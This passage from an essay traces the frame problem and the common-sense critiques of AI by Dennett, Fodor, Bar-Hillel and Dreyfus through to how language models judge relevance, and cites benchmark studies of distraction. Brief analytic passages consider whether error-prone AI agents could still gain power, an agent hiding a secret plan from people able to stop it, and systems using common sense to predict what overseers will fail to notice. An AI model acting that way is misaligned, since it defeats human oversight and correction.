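In 1991 Reiter published a solution that does without default rules. The programmer writes one "successor-state axiom" for each property, which states everything that can change it. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives the axiom for color. After any action, an object has color c if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- The action was painting the object color c.
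- The object already had color c, and the action was not painting it a different color.

"Any action" includes moving the block, opening a door and electing a prime minister, so this one axiom replaces every frame axiom about color. In the example, block A was blue before the move, and moving is not painting, so the program can now prove that A is still blue.

By Soutchanski's count, the older method needs up to 2 × m × n frame axioms for m actions and n properties, because each action may need one axiom for a property staying true and another for it staying false. Reiter's method needs n successor-state axioms and m axioms that state when each action is possible. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the total falls from as many as 200,000 to 1,100. This count leaves out some routine axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions.

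The saving depends on the programmer having listed every cause of change. Reiter put the word "sometimes" in the paper's title. The method works for actions that happen one at a time and have definite results, and only if the programmer has spelled out every indirect effect beforehand.

Default rules recovered as well. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz observed that the Yale example had tested a version based on abnormalities, not Reiter's own 1980 rule. In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already handled negation much as Reiter's defaults did, and later software used his rule in practical applications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". The problem was therefore never a permanent barrier, even to symbolic AI. But a complete list of what can change each property is feasible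 only for a closed world such as a table of blocks.

### Dennett's three robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the wider problem with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

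Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls and is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits still outside the room. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, and then the bomb goes off.

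More knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett imagined giving the robot the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the moving wagon. It would still have had to find that one probability among all the others in time. Similarly, a walking encyclopedia would walk off a cliff if it could not find what it contained about cliffs and gravity when it needed it.

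Programmers had a shortcut, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "sleeping dog" strategy. A program updates only the facts that its action directly concerns and leaves the rest unchanged. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard records only the cup's new position. This takes little time, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has the wrong location for the spoon, as R1 did for the bomb.

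Dennett thought that people face the problem too. Making a midnight snack requires knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that turkey on a plate moves when the plate does. People use such facts without noticing, and no one could explain how. Dennett credited AI research with discovering a question that generations of philosophers had overlooked.

### Fodor's argument

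The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned the problem into an argument against a theory of the mind. Fodor thought that much of human thinking consisted of computation over sentence-like representations, but doubted that this could explain how people decide what to believe. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through several of Fodor's works, has roughly these steps:

1. Anything a person knows may turn out to bear on any other question.
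2. A program that reasons with stored sentences has time to consider only a few of them.
3. It therefore has to pick out the relevant sentences before it considers them.
4. Any fixed rule for doing so will sometimes exclude the one that matters, because of step 1.
5. So a program of this kind cannot form beliefs as people do.

Step 1 is plausible. Fodor remarked that botany could in principle bear on astronomy, and tree rings have since revealed solar storms from more than a thousand years ago. Relevance also changes with the task. If a robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, the important change is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the exposed shelf matters more. A programmer might add rules for recognizing the situation, but Hubert Dreyfus objected that the program would then need more rules to decide when those applied. *Why artificial intelligence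 has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) illustrates this regress with bets on a horse race.

Steps 2 and 3 are more doubtful. A large store of knowledge need not be slow to search, since a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins among billions in a fraction of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the engine does not have to work out that bananas and mandolins are the things to look for. Other critics said that a program could use rough rules and make mistakes, as people do. Fodor replied that this left the original question open, because someone still had to say how the rules separate what to consider from what to ignore.

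Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same when something happens. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would plan with such a concept, but Fodor wanted to know what principle excludes it. The assumption that most things stay the same works only for someone who already has sensible concepts.

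Fodor concluded that one theory of the mind was incomplete, and Dennett wanted to understand how people think before they act. None of this was an argument about safety. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) described the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in context. On that description, people are proof that some physical system can do it. Dennett's essay comes closest to mentioning dangerous machines in a researcher's joke that the field had given up on intelligent robots and would instead design a gun to destroy anyone else's.

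A skeptic could still have used Fodor's argument to reassure people. A machine that cannot tell what matters will either act blindly or sit outside the room like R2D1, and neither seems likely to take over the world. But this reasoning also assumes that all capable machines would be of the kind Fodor described, and that a machine would have to judge relevance nearly perfectly before it could gain power.

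### Relevance without explicit rules

Large language models do not satisfy the first of these premises. They have no list of sentences about the world to revise after each action, so the logical frame problem does not arise for them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how they use context instead. The network represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, which it revises over many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much information each word should take from the others and combines the information in those proportions. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class".

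The network learns the rules that set the proportions during training, because drawing on the wrong words makes its predictions worse. In this sense the model picks out what is relevant without anyone writing explicit rules for it. "Relevant" here means useful for predicting text, but people wrote most of the text, so what is useful for predicting it is often what people consider relevant. The models also learn human concepts from the text, since representing refrigerators, for example, helps a network predict ordinary writing far more than representing fridgeons does.

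Attention also removes the need to select sentences before considering them, because any word in the model's input can influence any later one. In a text of 1,000 words, comparing each word with every earlier one takes about 500,000 comparisons, and ordinary AI hardware does huge numbers of these in parallel. R2D1 had to deduce a consequence before it could dismiss it, whereas attention gives an unhelpful word a low weight without deducing anything. The model also doesn't have to search through a list of stored facts, because its knowledge is in its parameters.

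Whether this solves the frame problem depends on what a solution is meant to provide. Fodor wanted an explanation of how minds judge relevance, and a network with billions of weights can work without providing one. Dennett coined the term "cognitive wheel" for a mechanism that may do its job well without resembling anything in the brain. A psychologist might reasonably say that language models avoid Fodor's question. But someone who wants to know whether machines can act sensibly in an open world has no reason to care whether they do it the way brains do.

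The remaining question is how well language models judge relevance. A model can have two pieces of knowledge and fail to connect them, as R1 did. Dennett suspected that people rarely paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they look at how things are going. Language models learn from such stories in their training data, and an agent can partly make up for missed connections by checking the result of each action. An agent that looked at the wagon after pulling it out of the room would have seen the bomb.

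### A test with ten facts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Shoko Oka (2025) tried to measure this ability directly. The prompt cast the model as a city guide and listed ten facts, including that children were playing in the square, mimosas were in bloom in a park, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and trains were running late. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to say which facts mattered, which it could ignore and what route to take. The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. The train delays were irrelevant to the walk to the library but became relevant with the second request.

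Oka gave the prompt to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran it five times with each. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10 on each of six criteria, such as the selection of relevant information and the ability to adapt, for a maximum of 60 points.

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
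| Phi-3 mini | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, compressed version | 19.0 |
| Six other small models | 0 to 10 |

The ranking of the four leading models means little. GPT-4o judged all four, including itself, and gave the two highest scores to itself and another OpenAI model. Oka did not compare its scores with those of human judges. Several of the small models gave the same answer all five times, so their five runs amount to one. The prompt also contained no map, so it is hard to say what the best route would have been.

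A more basic weakness is that the prompt supplied the facts, so a model only had to sort ten items. R1D1 had to find the important consequence among an unlimited number that nobody had listed. Still, the result shows that the larger models of early 2025 could sort relevant from irrelevant facts in an ordinary situation and explain their reasons, which is more than Dennett's robots managed. Some of the smallest models gave no usable answer, so their low scores may reflect a general inability to follow instructions rather than poor judgment of relevance.

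### Distraction by irrelevant text

Better evidence comes from problems with a definite answer. Researchers add irrelevant details to problems that a model can solve and count how many more mistakes it makes. In 2023 Freda Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues did this with school arithmetic in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. For example, they put a sentence about Maria's rent into a question about Lucy's bank balance. Models of that time became much less accurate, although telling them to ignore irrelevant information helped.

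In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details that were easier to mistake for relevant ones. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. Small models did worst, but accuracy also fell for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

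Irrelevant information still distracted reasoning models in 2025. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Meghana Rajeev, Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues used a weaker model to find distracting sentences, then tried them on stronger ones. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The same year, Aryo Gema, Alexander Hägele and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that more reasoning could make the distraction worse. They asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant probability about the varieties. Claude models of the time became more distracted the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction better but had other weaknesses.

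These experiments show that models learn what is relevant only imperfectly, and that they make mistakes most adults would not. In 2026, Millière and Buckner still listed brittleness as a serious concern, noting that superficial changes to a task can make performance collapse. They also warned that a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability in question. For instance, school problems normally contain no useless numbers, so a model may have learned from thousands of them that every number matters. Even if a small error rate doubles, most of the answers are still right.

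The models tested from 2023 to 2025 are also no longer the best ones. In 2026, AI systems found long proofs that required them to select useful ideas from a very large body of mathematics and keep track of them throughout the argument. They could hardly have done this if irrelevant facts regularly distracted them. Mathematical research is close to what Fodor had in mind, since he compared ordinary belief to scientific reasoning, where a useful fact may come from anywhere. The proofs are weaker evidence of how a system copes when someone deliberately plants misleading material.

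### Does imperfect judgment protect anyone?

People judge relevance imperfectly too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The typical estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. Dennett noted that people planning to move a piano often run into obstacles they could easily have foreseen. People with these failings have still built empires and won wars. So a machine does not need perfect judgment of relevance to gain power, and the reassuring argument fails at its second premise.

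An AI agent's mistakes could still protect people if they added up. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and at each one the agent has a 1 percent chance of overlooking something vital. If a single oversight ruins the plan, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten oversights, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The protection is greatest where an oversight cannot be repaired, for example when it reveals a secret plan to the people who could stop it. The protection shrinks as agents make fewer mistakes or get better at correcting them, and it is weak against a system that can fail several times and still try again.

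Overlooking what matters can also make a machine more dangerous. R1 carried out its plan competently and dragged a live bomb out of the room, where it could have killed anyone nearby. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a robot that has to move a box across a room and may knock over a vase in its path, because its goal doesn't mention vases. They remarked that this seemed related to the frame problem. Better judgment might not help, since the robot may know that the vase will break. In this case the people giving the instructions face the frame problem, because they cannot list everything they want the machine to leave unchanged.

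## Common sense that could not be written down

People leave most things out of an instruction because they expect the listener to know them already. In 1960 the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers could not translate as well as people because they lacked this unstated knowledge. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person working on machine translation full time (cited in Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger 2024, in *Machine Translation*). By 1958 there were about 250, and many of them thought a working system was close.

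### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel imagined a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Computers had no such knowledge, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable one to find the right meaning.

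Many researchers hoped to do without such knowledge. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a computer could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel thought this worked only for intelligent readers. A program that connects pens with inkstands will correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure. The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that uses only a list of neighboring words cannot distinguish them.

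When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the right circumstances.

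Bar-Hillel admitted that a whole scientific article might contain no sentences like the one about the pen. But if they turn up even occasionally, a person has to check every translation. He therefore wanted researchers to give up on fully automatic high-quality translation and build tools for human translators. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program settles all but four words, which have three possible meanings each. Only 81 renderings remain, and the job looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent, with a few percent out of reach forever.

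Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) was more categorical, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, broadly agreed with his critique. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding for it ended.

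### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Hubert Dreyfus extended Bar-Hillel's point about endless facts from translation to intelligence in general. RAND, a research organization in California, had hired him to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, the two vigorously criticized his report, and RAND released it over their objections.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He saw the same early success and later disappointment in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought this happened because digital computers handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of information, while people can keep countless possibilities at the edge of awareness and leave an ambiguity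 unresolved until it matters. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-for-word translation, simple mazes | Success |
| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, difficult theorems | Slight progress |
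| Informal activity | Ordinary language, riddles, everyday problems | Failure |

Machines have since mastered chess and Go and proved difficult theorems, so he was wrong about complex formal systems. His reasons for expecting failure in informal activity were more interesting. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book that made him famous, he attributed four assumptions to AI researchers, which Brey explains as follows:

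- **Biological:** The brain processes symbols in much the same way as a digital computer.
- **Psychological:** The mind thinks by applying formal rules to symbols.
- **Epistemological:** Formal rules that do not depend on context can express everything people know, whether or not the mind uses such rules.
- **Ontological:** The world, as far as people can know it, consists of definite elements that are independent of one another.

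Dreyfus found little evidence for the biological and psychological assumptions, but symbolic AI did not need them, since a machine doesn't have to work the way a person does. It depended on the epistemological assumption, because its programs contained only what people had managed to express in rules.

Brey's example of the difficulty is the word "hot", which can mean high in temperature or spicy. A programmer can add a rule that "hot" means spicy when the text is about a peppery dish. But a peppery dish may also have just come out of the oven, so the rule needs a second rule for its exceptions, and the second rule will have exceptions too. People stop this regress with common sense, which the rules were supposed to supply.

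### Know-how and the body

Dreyfus thought common sense was hard to write down because it consists mostly of skills. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992), a revised edition of his earlier book, relied on a theory of skill developed by his brother Stuart, an engineer. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules about material and control of the center. With experience, the player learns to notice features that depend on the position, such as a weak king's side, and then to judge what matters for a particular plan. A grandmaster simply sees what to do. Researchers such as Feigenbaum replied that experts must still be following the rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that anyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

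He believed that everyone is an expert at ordinary life. People have crawled and walked around so many rooms that they ignore the dust unless they are cleaning and the windows unless they are hot. Giving presents is also a skill. In some societies, returning an identical object at once is an insult, and the right time for a return gift depends on the occasion. People there manage this without consulting a list of rules. They can also invent a new kind of gift that others recognize as just right, although no earlier list could have included it.

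Dreyfus argued that common sense depends partly on having a body. He thought people understand ideas such as inside and outside, or within reach and out of reach, by moving around, and that their needs and feelings make some things in a situation matter more than others. His opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, feelings and long practice in dealing with people, all of which might have helped her understand the books.

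Brey found this part of the theory unclear. Dreyfus might have meant that intelligence is spread throughout the body, or only that it cannot develop without one. Brey considered the first claim implausible for abstract thought, since people who lose limbs or become paralyzed can reason as well as before. The claim about development was harder to test in 1992, because no system without a body had yet learned from an enormous number of books.

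### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the most detailed early reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of technical incompetence and made several objections that are still useful.

Papert objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For instance, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would need to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check the items one by one. Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the tasks had been too much for the machines of the 1950s, a machine with a million times the capacity might succeed. He complained that Dreyfus's theory had "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

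Papert called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to credit people with infinite abilities and then point out that computers are finite. People have finite brains, so whatever they do with an "infinity of facts" must be possible for something finite. He also rejected arguments based on how thinking feels. A person looking at a clear blue sky doesn't notice the separate light-sensitive cells in the retina, and a chess player who sees the right move at a glance may be just as unaware of how the brain found it.

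These objections are sound, and the one about size now looks prescient. But Papert also insisted that AI was making steady progress, which was not true of language understanding. By the 1970s researchers were trying to write programs that could follow children's stories, and Dreyfus noted that the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Papert had no better idea of where common sense would come from. In 1969 he and Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the same university, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of simple neural networks. The book helped turn researchers away from neural networks, the approach that eventually worked.

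### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, the creator of EURISKO, set out to write common sense down. In a project called Cyc, he aimed to record what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat planned to take ten years and expected Cyc to eventually learn by reading. Dreyfus reported that Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

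Dreyfus predicted that Lenat's Cyc project would fail. People usually find it easier to recall what is relevant as they learn more about a subject, but a program with more facts and rules has more to search through. Lenat's remedy was to add knowledge about how to search, which Dreyfus thought would probably make the problem worse.

In a well-known anecdote about Cyc, the program was working through a story in which a man called Fred shaves with an electric razor. It concluded that Fred had electrical parts while he was shaving. Because its knowledge base included the fact that people have no such parts, it asked whether he was still a person.

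By 2001 Cyc had more than a million assertions, and its owners were marketing it for uses such as searching databases. Brey noted that nobody still expected it to solve machine translation, which it should have done if its common sense had matched a human's. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), put the total after 40 years at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars. Businesses found uses for Cyc, but it never came to learn mainly by reading. The outcome is much as Dreyfus predicted, and nobody has tried harder to write common sense down, though a single project cannot prove that it is impossible.

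### What Dreyfus said about neural networks

Dreyfus's arguments about regress and know-how support the claim that nobody can write common sense down as rules, but not the claim that no machine can learn it. People acquire know-how from examples and practice, so a machine that learned from examples might acquire it too.

In 1965 Dreyfus admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain, by solving the equations that describe it. The program would follow rules about the physics of the brain, not rules about boxes or gifts. He dismissed the possibility because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. A neural network on an ordinary computer does something similar in a much simplified form, with rules only for multiplying and adding numbers.

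In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted symbolic AI, which took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, with neural networks, which started from learning and relied on statistics. By 1992 Dreyfus regarded the networks as welcome support for his criticism of symbolic AI. One network, NETtalk, had learned to read English text aloud from examples of correct pronunciation. Researchers looked inside it for general features it had discovered, and found none that appeared consistently when they retrained it from a different starting point. Dreyfus concluded that a skill does not require a theory of the subject.

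Dreyfus still expected neural networks to fail as a route to human-like intelligence, and wrote that the approach was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail". His main worry was generalization. He told the story of an army network that had supposedly learned to spot tanks among trees, but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day. The writer Gwern Branwen later searched for the story's origin and found no good evidence that it happened. Networks do make mistakes of this kind, though, and Dreyfus thought they could avoid them only by sharing people's sense of what counts as similar.

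Learning what is relevant also seemed to require an impossible amount of data. A feature may matter only in combination with others, and 30 features, each present or absent, can occur in about a billion combinations. A program that kept separate statistics for each combination would never see enough examples. Dreyfus thought the brain might manage this because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, a scale he considered "far beyond current or foreseeable computers".

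Dreyfus saw a dilemma for AI. With symbolic AI, researchers would have to write down everything that people understand simply by being human. With a learning machine they would not, but the machine would have to resemble people closely enough to generalize as they do. Dreyfus thought building such a machine was at least as unlikely as writing everything down.

Large language models have avoided the dilemma without closely resembling people. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the number of connections Dreyfus gave for the brain. A network uses the same weights in every situation instead of keeping separate statistics for each combination of features, so what it learns from one example also changes how it treats similar ones. People with bodies, needs and a culture wrote the examples, so human concerns shape the model even though it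 has none of the experiences behind them. This does not settle what a robot would need to act in a room.

### Machine translation without an encyclopedia

Translation is a good test of the claim about learning, because researchers have tried every approach on it. Centrone and colleagues compare the approaches on two sentences: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system of hand-written rules that handles one sentence at a time may well translate "duck" into French as the bird. A system that assembles translations from stored examples gets it right if its database contains something similar. A statistical system learns from large collections of translated texts that "duck" near "football" usually means lowering the head. Language models learn from far more text and use the whole passage.

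The word "football" makes this example easier than Bar-Hillel's inkstand, for which a program also has to determine which object is inside the other. Current language models handle both. When asked to translate the story of Little John, they choose the word for a playpen. They have something like the universal encyclopedia that he called chimerical, but nobody had to compile it. Bar-Hillel had considered statistics and thought little of them. His full report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticizing their "overestimation".

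By 2024 general-purpose language models were beating systems built specifically for translation. At WMT that year, the field's main annual comparison, professional evaluators placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organizers nevertheless called their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could resolve the meaning of "pen". But human translators still check many legal, medical and literary texts, as he recommended, because even a rare error matters when the text is important.

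### The Winograd Schema Challenge

A fluent translation may hide a lack of understanding, so researchers looked for a more direct test of common sense. Lenat had pointed out that sentences like "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" are difficult to interpret. "It" means the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," "it" would mean the window. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. He named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and had used a similar example.

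In a typical pair, the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, or because it is too small. The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase when "big" becomes "small". Levesque and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wanted questions that any adult would find obvious but that a program could not answer from grammar or simple word statistics. Bar-Hillel's sentences about the inkstand work on the same principle.

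At a 2016 competition based on the test, the best program got 58 percent of the questions right, not far above chance and well below the 90 percent needed to reach the next round. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used language models to calculate which sentence was more probable, for example "because the trophy is too big" or "because the suitcase is too big". This raised the score on a standard set of 273 questions to 64 percent. By the end of 2019, a language model with extra training on thousands of similar questions reached 90 percent, close to human performance.

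*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, accepted that machines had passed the test but not that they had common sense. It treated the episode as a warning about using one narrow task to measure intelligence. Its authors also included Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of neural networks. Davis and Marcus had both promoted the test, and Davis had also written a skeptical reply to Bostrom.

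Critics had some grounds for doubting the 90 percent score that models reached in 2019. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. A program that always chooses the trophy gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. Scores fell sharply, and the researchers also found unintended clues in some questions. The models of 2019 therefore had less common sense than their score suggested. But critics who had proposed the test because they thought it required common sense could hardly discount every later success. Later models answer new questions of this kind without special training, explain their answers, and act on them in longer tasks.

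### Was Dreyfus right?

Recent writers disagree about what this means for Dreyfus. Centrone and colleagues think the success of language models in translation calls his critique into question, at least judging by behavior alone. They read him as requiring machines to grasp a sentence in its context, and they consider training on vast amounts of text a rough substitute. Schuering and Schmid write in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that hybrid AI, which combines learned models with symbolic reasoning, is "coming closer to disproving" his claims.

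Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, are more sympathetic to Dreyfus. They show that a famous story about him is false. Newspapers reported that he had said no computer would ever beat a 10-year-old at chess, when he had only reported that one program lost to a 10-year-old in 1960. He did, however, classify chess as an "uncomputable" game. In their reconstruction, he reasoned by elimination that a program would have to examine every line of play, find a mathematical shortcut, or use rules of thumb taken from experts, and that none of these would be enough.

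Martin and Williams think he overlooked the possibility that a machine could use human skill without anyone putting it into rules. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen and that had led to wins. The games preserved the experts' judgment in particular positions, which general rules would have lost. Martin and Williams see a similarity to generative AI, which also draws on an enormous record of what people have done.

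This is the most convincing of the three accounts, because it identifies the step that failed. Dreyfus was right that experts cannot state everything they know, but a machine can learn from the traces that knowledge leaves in what they write and do. The success of neural networks weakens his case less than it seems to, since he had said they were a better model of skill than rules. A hybrid system would be stronger evidence against him only if its hand-written part supplied the common sense, and so far the learned part has supplied nearly all of it. He was badly wrong, however, to claim that a learning machine would need something like a human body and upbringing before it could make sense of ordinary language.

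### Common-sense errors in 2025 and 2026

Models still make some mistakes that look absurd. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died, saying "he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin and colleagues changed the riddle so that it identified the surgeon as the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

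SimpleBench, a collection of more than 200 trick questions, includes one about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after several minutes. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, though the numbers in the question suggest a calculation. A small group of people averaged 84 percent. The best model scored 42 percent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76 percent in November 2025.

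In February 2026 the AI company Opper asked 53 models whether someone who wanted to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. In the first round, 42 recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Only five models answered correctly in all ten further attempts. But more than a quarter of the 10,000 people surveyed also got the question wrong.

In all these cases, the wording resembles a familiar question with a standard answer, and the model gives that answer. Bar-Hillel had warned of something similar. If a Russian word nearly always has the same meaning in chemistry papers, a program will use that meaning every time, and the exception will produce a sentence that makes sense but is wrong. Such errors are hard to notice, and they matter when nobody checks the output. But the models' errors are poor evidence of a fixed limit, because these tests consist of questions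 picked for being ones that models get wrong, and the best models have improved quickly on them.

### What the argument implied about danger

Bar-Hillel was writing about translation and drew no conclusion about safety. Dreyfus came closer to the subject when he discussed Minsky's prediction that programs capable of improving themselves would start a rapid evolution, and that once they crossed this threshold "the world will not be the same". Dreyfus answered this prediction, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion, by examining STUDENT, a program for solving algebra problems in simple English that Minsky had praised for its "enormous 'learning potential'". STUDENT always treated "times" as an operator, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as a multiplication. Dreyfus thought nobody could reasonably expect self-improving machines to develop from such a program.

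Dreyfus was right about STUDENT. But his answer removes the threat only while machines remain incompetent, and gives no reason to think that a machine with common sense would be harmless. He was more worried about people. According to Brey, he feared that they would come to think of themselves as calculating machines and stop valuing their own intuition.

His account of skill also suggests a reason for concern once machines become competent. People could, at least in principle, read the rules in a symbolic program and look for mistakes. If expertise is know-how that nobody can put into rules, a machine that learns it will not contain a readable list of rules either, as researchers found when they looked inside NETtalk. Common sense about what someone means and expects helps a system follow instructions, but it also helps the system work out what that person will believe and fail to notice.

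## Bodies, hands and skill in the physical world

Skills such as buttoning a shirt or finding a key at the bottom of a bag have proved harder to automate than chess or algebra, and some people have taken this as a reason not to fear AI. Language models learned common sense from what people wrote, but people write much less about how to do these things, because they do them without much thought.

### Moravec's paradox

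In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described what became known as Moravec's paradox. *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, paraphrases the passage as saying that computers can fairly easily do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. This is called a paradox because people find algebra difficult and walking easy.

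Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a machine does not have to be very good to match them. Walking feels easy only because people don't notice how much work the brain does. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, thousands of times what the fastest computers of 1988 could do.

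Later events fit this explanation only partly. Vision is ancient, yet neural networks became good at recognizing objects in photographs soon after 2012, and computers handled language badly for decades even though it is recent. Whether people had already recorded a skill has been a better guide to whether machines would learn it. The internet holds billions of photographs and pages of text but almost no data on what fingers feel.

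Despite the paradox named after him, Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, and he looked forward to their taking over from people.

### Brooks and intelligence from the bottom up

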